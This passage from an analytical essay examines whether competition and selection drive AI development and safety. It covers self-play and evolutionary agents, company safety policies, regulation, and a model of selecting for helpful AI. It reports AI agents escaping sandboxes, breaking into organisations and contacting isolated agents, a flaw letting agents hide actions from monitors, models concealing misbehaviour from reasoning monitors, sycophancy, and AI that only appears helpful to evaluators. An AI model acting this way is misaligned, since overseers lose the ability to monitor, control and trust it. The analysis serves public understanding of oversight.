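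González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an illustrative starting point. They chose several uncertain values, such as the energy needed to maintain a memory, partly because those values fitted human growth when every problem was ecological. This may have favoured the ecological explanation. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that the model has no cultural dynamics and that some results depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when people who were already skilled kept benefiting from further learning, which culture may have made possible.

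Using a later version of the model, González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that brains could triple in size without any direct selection for larger brains. Selection favours fertility, and brain size rises with it because the two are linked during development. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the results with fossils. The final brain sizes fit well, but some of the paths to them don't. For example, the simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000. They also know of few data that could show how early humans divided their time among the four kinds of problem.

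On all of these accounts, selection acted throughout human evolution, but conflict may have contributed little to intelligence. Someone who agrees with Land could reply that the 2018 model keeps the population constant, so one family line can grow only if others shrink. That is rivalry even if nobody fights or deceives anyone, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that minds become intelligent by defeating other minds.

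### Learning by playing against oneself

Some AI systems have learned through competition, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A search then explores possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the game's result. The improved network plays both sides of the next games, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

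AlphaZero shows that conflict can drive learning without selection. In every decisive game it plays against itself, one side wins at the other's expense, but different versions of the program don't compete to be copied. They did in an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, where a new network replaced the current best one only if it won at least 55 per cent of their games. AlphaZero's developers dropped this test and updated a single network continuously.

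Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of agents in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when they were all out of sight, and seekers scored when they could see a hider. Nobody rewarded the agents for touching the objects, but over hundreds of millions of games they went through six phases:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
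2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. The hiders locked the ramps out of reach.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters.
6. The hiders locked the boxes before the seekers could use them.

In hide-and-seek, each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem, so both teams learned from a series of challenges that no programmer had designed. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations, and these agents showed fewer skills that people would recognise as useful. This is good evidence that competition can be an efficient way to train agents. However, on a set of five new tasks, agents trained on hide-and-seek clearly outperformed both comparison groups in only three. Their skills were also limited to what they could do with a few boxes and ramps.

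### Learning from text

Language models gained most of their early ability without an opponent. In pretraining, the training program applies a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next in a human text. The penalty falls as p rises. By 2020, this method had produced GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each task.

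Language models learn from text written by people, whose minds evolved under selection and who often wrote to win arguments, customers or wars. The models therefore don't show that intelligence can arise from nothing without competition, but they do show that a developer can reuse what an earlier process produced without repeating it. The second point matters more for a forecast about AGI, because developers already have the text.

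Reinforcement learning has since improved models a great deal, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can usually check the answer. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. The attempts compete in a sense, but they all come from one model.

### Evolving coding agents

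Evolutionary search fits the analogy with nature better. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely available in practice, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Boudry compared to breeding corn, relies on tests instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, usually favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. Each one edits its own code to create a new agent, which attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, and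 from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes around it, such as better editing tools and making several attempts before choosing one.

The agents compete only for chances to be copied and never confront one another. The competition is not ruthless, because weaker agents stay in the archive and may still be copied. When the researchers kept only the latest version, the system improved much less. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, so strictly eliminating weaker agents would have ended the lineage that produced it. These findings fit poorly with Land's account of progress.

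Researchers have since changed different parts of the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well may be poor at designing better agents. Another successor, Hyperagents, gives agents more control by letting them rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, which has brought gains in several fields, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

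### Who sets the rules

In all of these systems, people decided what counted as success and could stop the training, though this didn't let them foresee the result. Baker and colleagues hadn't expected the seekers to ride on boxes, which was possible only because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. But they could have corrected the simulation and run the contest again. No single company can correct a market this way when customers reward the wrong thing, and nobody can do so in the ecosystem scenario.

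People can also lose control of a training contest gradually. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change how the archive works or which agents have offspring, but its designers suggest lifting this restriction in future work. If agents chose their own standard of success as well as their own changes, people would no longer set the rules, even if the process still ran inside a laboratory.

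Developers can train AI systems with or without competition. A government could forbid AI agents from competing freely for computing power on the internet and still let developers use self-play. But even a language model trained without an opponent is sold in competition with rival models, under pressures its developer doesn't control.

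## What AI companies and governments have done under competition

If competition erodes restraint, companies will loosen their safety rules as rivals catch up and keep training when something goes wrong. If people hold back once they can see a danger, companies will stop after a serious incident even though stopping helps their rivals. Evidence since 2025 supports both. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened written promises before the summer 2026 break-ins by their models came to light, and both slowed some of their work afterwards.

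### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide how much protection a powerful model needs. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

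OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company set four conditions for doing so: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

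The case for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, someone who tries both models succeeds about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent before the rival's release. The condition about overall risk ought to forbid OpenAI from then relaxing its safeguards until they stopped only 60 per cent, because the success rate would rise to 70 per cent, even though OpenAI would still be more protective than the rival.

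The answer changes if the people who could get past OpenAI's weaker safeguards already get past the rival's. The success rate then stays at 50 per cent, and OpenAI could relax its rules without breaking any of the four conditions. OpenAI would judge which case is closer to the truth, although that is hard to measure.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework singled out this clause. If several companies adopted similar clauses, the least careful developer could lower everyone's standards, since the others would only have to be somewhat more careful.

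Competition doesn't explain every change in the rules, though. In the same revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, and it now handles it in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. OpenAI didn't present the removal as a response to competitors. It said the framework should track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or irreversible.

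Anthropic was more open about competition. As Semafor describes its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would stop training once a model reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the protections each would need to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause, so Anthropic no longer promises to do so if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of its safety work and reports on the risks of its models, with provision for outside review. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

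Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

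This is the clearest evidence that competition erodes restraint, because the company named competition as a reason. The argument may still be correct. In RogerDearnaley's illustrative numbers, too, a careful company made things worse by dropping out alone. But a rule that applies only when the company is comfortably ahead gives no protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

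Both companies can also rewrite their rules at any time. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July, less than five months after version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. How the companies responded when their own systems misbehaved is a better test of their restraint.

### What the companies paused

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the following two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer.

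OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from them. OpenAI said none of the routes to the internet would have been trivial to use undetected by its monitors. It repaired the faults and resumed on 1 October.

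The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

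The pause did lead to repairs, but they may not have been enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

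| Step | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use, with internet access barred during training |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Permanent for that version | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later |
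| Anthropic's delay to its next model | A higher internal standard | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Concern about AI that improves itself | Use of a new frontier model to make the next one more capable | 14 days after training | Security and safety research, once the company judges the model safe for internal use |

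Companies have usually stopped after their own accidents. Anthropic's delay is the main exception, since Amodei says that no incident prompted it. But the company had already reported in July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. These findings may have influenced the delay even if it was voluntary.

Besides delaying its next model's pretraining, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and related work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens have left teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models), and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its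 internal systems. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models, but this restraint has limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most powerful lines. Amodei called the launch delays "costly".

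The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want new models as quickly as possible. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement and raised about $81 billion, so this pressure is plausible. But Anthropic describes the wait as a trial, and a company might keep a first trial short even without pressure from investors. It also announced the delay while its share price was volatile, when it had good reason to reassure investors that the next model was on schedule.

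The pauses support the idea that people hold back when they can see a danger, but someone has to notice the danger first. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during a test of its ability to hack. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so customers, regulators and rivals had no chance to respond for four months. Anthropic's staff found its three cases by going back through old records.

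The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, and agents that can move freely through its systems could expose its own secrets. Commercial pressure can therefore favour a short pause after an embarrassing failure, just as it led airlines to take crashes seriously. It gives a company much less reason to stop for a danger that would mostly harm strangers or that the company could hide.

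### How far one company can delay the rest

A pause can give a company time to repair its own systems, or it can delay the arrival of more dangerous AI anywhere. The length of that delay depends heavily on the company's lead. If a company leads its nearest rival by L months and pauses for T months, the rival will take L months to reach the point where the leader stopped, so the pause can delay progress beyond that point by at most the smaller of T and L.

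Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, its six-week delay could hold back the frontier by up to six weeks. If it led by two weeks, the delay could hold back the frontier by at most two weeks, and if another company was level with it, the delay wouldn't slow the frontier at all.

Developers who publish their models' weights limit what even a joint pause can achieve. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If every company with closed models stopped for a year while open development continued at the same speed, the open models would catch up after about four months and lead for the other eight. OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about a tenth of the four-month gap, and Anthropic's six weeks would use up about a third.

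The gap isn't fixed, however. Followers copy the leaders' methods and train on answers from the leaders' models, so they would probably progress more slowly if the leaders stopped. An average gap in test scores can also understate the differences in how well models do real work. Both points suggest that the leaders could gain more than four months by stopping, though not how much more.

Companies also keep working during a pause. According to UA.News, Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller research projects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Lifland expects the delay to gain only a few days for the same reason.

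Rivals kept releasing products during the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when Anthropic had planned to start training its next model. These releases show that one company's caution didn't lead the other to hold back its products. They don't prove that either company took advantage of its rival's pause, because both were releasing models frequently anyway.

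Repairs are still valuable. OpenAI's repairs made its systems harder to escape from, regardless of what Anthropic and Google were doing, and better protection for model weights would help Anthropic even if it delayed nobody. An 11-day pause may be long enough for repairs, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attempted anything on the scale needed to give researchers time to learn how to control much more capable AI.

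The record also doesn't show what a company would do if caution meant losing its lead altogether. Anthropic's February policy suggests it would keep developing AI. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes real short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

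### Safety practices that rivals copied

Competition has spread at least one cautious practice. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Amodei says the accord AI companies signed at the White House recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

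This fits what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. He admits that it works best when the careful company leads, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race.

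Companies can also copy the use of evaluators fairly easily, because evaluators don't stop them from training or selling anything. Matching a rival's commitment to slow down would be much harder. Amodei wants an exemption from American competition law so that companies can coordinate, and Constantin adds that there is nobody in Europe they could ask for one.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced the training delay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Katzke and Futerman describe the same trust problem between states.

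OpenAI's answer is a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. To decide where the thresholds fall, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The formula builds on the penalty that developers use in pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. Raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Lower scores mean better predictions.

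Perplexity is a simple measure, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on it despite the commercial sensitivity. But it depends on which text the developer uses and how the model divides that text into pieces, so rivals would need a common test. It also tracks only part of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at writing code or breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous system, which is why the other tests would matter.

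Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. This sounds firmer than the April 2025 clause because it makes no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI has not yet faced a situation where keeping this promise would mean letting a rival build superintelligence first.

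### What governments have required

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump's administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.) The companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Because rivals made the same promises together, each put itself at less of a competitive disadvantage than it would have by acting alone. However, the accord is voluntary and has no legal penalty for breaking it.

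The accord doesn't limit the pace of development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that people have to watch it and be careful. Some members of Congress want much stronger restrictions. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

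California has gone further than the federal government, though with a milder law than the one its legislature first passed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and held developers responsible for catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

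SB 53 might not have made the break-ins of 2026 public any sooner, because a model that breaks into a company during a badly configured test may not count as a critical incident. The law's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations.

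These fines are tiny compared with the companies' value. Scripps News puts Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion, so a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of it. The laws rely more on publicity, since prosecutors, journalists and customers can cite a company's published safety framework if the company ignores it.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum. But the EU's authority depends on access to its market. A developer could keep a dangerous model inside its American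 offices, or delay its European launch, while continuing its research.

Governments, like companies, face competitive pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state rules would hold America back in its race with its adversaries. Amodei, by contrast, wants any federal law to be a minimum and would let states impose stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations.

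### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

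Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. This could be useful even between states that distrust each other. Americans are also safer when Chinese companies test their models for dangerous behaviour, and sharing a testing method needn't reveal how to build the model.

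Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. But the governments left the military agreement out of their written statements, so it is unclear what either side has promised.

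Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that commitment did appear in writing. What Bessent describes covers far more decisions, which makes it harder to check. An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just approved it.

Military competition could also make such a promise hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, he warns, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. This is similar to Hendrycks's example of autonomous weapons in wartime. Liao wants both governments to work out in detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war, before such an error happens.

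The United States and China are still competing openly. After the summit, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it allows some under licence, such as Nvidia's H200. Neither government has agreed to slow its AI development or to let the other inspect its data centres. A company that wants to slow down without being overtaken by Chinese rivals can therefore so far rely only on its own lead.

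The incident channel may still matter. If an AI agent attacked a foreign power station by mistake, the attack could look deliberate, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline did not limit either side's weapons. The two governments signed their first agreement to cap missile launchers nine years later, by which time each could use satellites to count the other's silos.

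## Whether human selection keeps AI systems beneficial

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. If he was right, restraint by companies and governments would matter less. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's idea into a mathematical model. It finds that natural selection can favour AI that helps people, but only while people support the helpful systems and those systems can't easily manage without people. Dog breeders have usually met both conditions, but AI developers may find this harder.

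### Why helping everyone isn't enough

In the model, a lineage consists of many instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. An instance earns resources, such as revenue, that pay for more instances in the next cycle of training and release. A selfish instance spends everything on copies. A helpful one gives up a fraction, c, of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. (Lo and Zhao call the two "self-directed" and "aligned".)

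Suppose a selfish lineage doubles in each cycle, while a helpful one with c = 0.2 grows by a factor of 1.6. The helpful lineage's work makes people richer, and they buy more chips for AI of every kind, which raises both growth factors by half, to 3 and 2.4. Both lineages now grow faster, but the helpful one still shrinks by a fifth relative to the selfish one in each cycle. After ten cycles, the ratio of helpful to selfish has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value. Helpfulness can spread only if the helpful lineage gets a benefit that its rivals don't.

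### Rescue after a shared failure

Lo and Zhao think people could provide this advantage by rescuing helpful systems after a failure. Instances of one lineage share weights, chips and software, so a single fault can stop all of them. In the model, such a fault occurs with probability p in each cycle, and the instances then need people to restore them. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The difference between the two probabilities, r, is 2s − 1.

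In a hypothetical example, three lineages start at the same size and go through 19 ordinary cycles and one shock. Helping people uses a fifth of an instance's resources, people never restore a selfish instance, and no lineage can repair itself. The entirely selfish lineage grows fastest until the shock and then dies out. The entirely helpful lineage survives the shock intact but gives up a fifth of its growth in every ordinary cycle. In the third lineage, a quarter of the instances are helpful. It loses the other three quarters in the shock but gives up only 5 per cent of its growth in each ordinary cycle, so it ends up about 6.5 times as large as the entirely helpful lineage. Selection therefore favours having some helpful instances as insurance against a shock.

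If people offer rescue but no other reward, the helpful share that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

or 0 if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. Here a is the lineage's own capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and helping is cheap. The second allows for selfish instances that people rescue by mistake, and the third for instances that the lineage restores itself. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

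| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair (a) | Calculation | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 − 0.119 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 − 0.119 − 0.119 | about 1% |

Small failures are enough to remove the incentive to help. With the same p and c, a lineage that can't repair itself stops helping if people's accuracy falls below about 83 per cent. Even with perfect accuracy, a lineage stops helping once it can repair itself about a quarter as well as people can repair it.

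The weakest part of this account is the idea that people would restore some copies of a model and not others. After a power failure, a company would normally restart every copy that customers pay for. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose instances all act alike, so it can't protect itself by mixing the two behaviours. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.2, complete helpfulness is favoured only if people choose correctly at least 98.6 per cent of the time, assuming the lineage can't repair itself.

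### Rewards in ordinary times

People can also reward helpful systems when nothing has gone wrong, for instance by paying more for them. Let B be the reward, as a fraction of what an instance ordinarily earns. Some of the reward goes to selfish instances by mistake, so helpful instances gain on average only rB more than the rest. If rB is at least c, the reward offsets the loss from helping in every cycle, and selection favours a completely helpful lineage even if shocks are rare. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of targeting in place of relatedness.

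If helping reduces a system's earnings by 20 per cent and people recognise helpful systems with 90 per cent accuracy, the reward for helping must be at least 25 per cent of ordinary earnings. At 60 per cent accuracy, it must be at least 100 per cent. This reward model describes today's market better than the rescue model does, since customers choose between AI products every day and shocks that stop a whole lineage are rare. It also supports Boudry and Friederich's view that buyers can select for good behaviour, provided they can recognise it.

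### How the incentive can disappear

An AI lineage can put resources into repairing itself instead of helping people. In the model, selection switches abruptly from favoring helping people to favoring self-repair once self-repair yields more recovery for the same resources. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's chance of being restored falls as the AI population grows, so eventually even a little capacity for self-repair yields more recovery than helping does.

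People may also stop checking which systems deserve support. Checking takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI, so people who don't check do better than those who do. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit the tendency to check, and selection can eliminate it unless enough people already check and get some private benefit from doing so. This part of the model has little bearing on the next few decades, because people can change their habits within a lifetime and governments can pay inspectors out of taxes.

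Even a lineage that helps people may not help enough to offset the harm from selfish instances. If AI becomes so numerous that its effects on people outweigh everything else, and one selfish instance does as much harm as one helpful instance does good, people need at least half the instances to be helpful. The 25 per cent in the table would be enough only if each helpful instance did at least three times as much good as a selfish one did harm.

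Lo and Zhao tested how often selection favours enough helpfulness by drawing 400,000 combinations of parameter values from ranges they chose for illustration. Selection did so in 2.4 per cent of the combinations with rescue alone, and in 36 per cent with a reward worth 20 per cent of ordinary earnings. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody knows the real values.

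In the model, AI that can't repair itself at all can do great harm, but it can't drive people to extinction. As the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to restore the machines after a shock, so the AI population shrinks too and people recover. Once AI can grow without human help, extinction becomes possible. One set of 1,000 simulations differed only in the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

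### When people punish selfish AI

For now people have more direct control, because they decide which systems to run and fund. Lo and Zhao therefore add a penalty that reduces the number of copies a system leaves if evaluators judge it selfish. A lineage can then stay selfish and incur the penalty, become helpful, only appear helpful, or copy itself outside human control.

In their example, becoming helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, appearing helpful by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. If the penalty removes less than about 12 per cent of a system's copies, staying selfish is the best strategy. Between 12 and 56 per cent, genuinely helpful systems grow fastest. Above 56 per cent, appearing helpful works better, because evaluators sometimes punish genuinely helpful systems by mistake, while those that specialise in appearing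 helpful always pass.

Better evaluation removes this problem. If evaluators misjudged only one instance in a hundred, any penalty above about 10 per cent, however severe, would favour genuine helpfulness. If they misjudged three in ten, no penalty would work. A regulator unsure how good its tests are would therefore do better to improve them before raising penalties.

Some evidence supports this part of the model. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 paper in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the AI models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

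Helpfulness that depends on penalties can also fade when the penalties end. Suppose helping puts a system at a 5 per cent disadvantage in each AI cycle, a human generation lasts 50 cycles, and people rescue helpful and selfish systems equally. Within one human generation, the ratio of completely helpful systems to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value. The change can be much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems to some extent. In three sets of simulations of this kind, the average helpful share stayed at or above 87 per cent during the first human generation after control ended, although it was falling towards a level between 20 and 48 per cent. Getting close to that level typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles. That would be 300 to 1,100 years with a new model every six months, but about two to six years with a new version every day.

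Lo and Zhao acknowledge several limitations. Most of their results assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, though their simulations show that this can take a long time. They greatly simplify how AI affects human numbers, and they leave out most of what companies and governments do. They also define alignment by what a system does, not by its goals, so the model doesn't cover a system that works out how people are selecting it and plans accordingly. Nobody has a record of shocks that could be used to estimate p. They therefore describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

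### When people reward the wrong trait

Lo and Zhao let people's accuracy range from one half, which is no better than guessing, to one. A ChatGPT update suggests that it can fall below one half. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with them excessively, even when what they said was harmful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored an earlier version.

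OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy being told that a bad business plan is brilliant and regret it a year later. If people reward flattery more often than honesty, they select for honesty less than half the time, and stronger selection makes the model less honest.

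People corrected the mistake quickly, which counts in favour of human selection. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI also concluded that developers should test for personality problems as they would for any other safety risk. But this flattery was crude enough for users to notice and joke about. A milder version might have lasted much longer, because each user sees only their own conversations and has little to compare them with.

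Users can also become attached to a model, as happened with GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, some because they missed its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite users' objections.

In Lo and Zhao's terms, people had rescued a system they believed had been good to them. These users may have been right, since they were defending the version without the April update and some relied on it for their work. But a company that wants to retire a model for safety reasons may face the same resistance, which will be strongest for the models that are best at winning people's affection.

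### Drift after training

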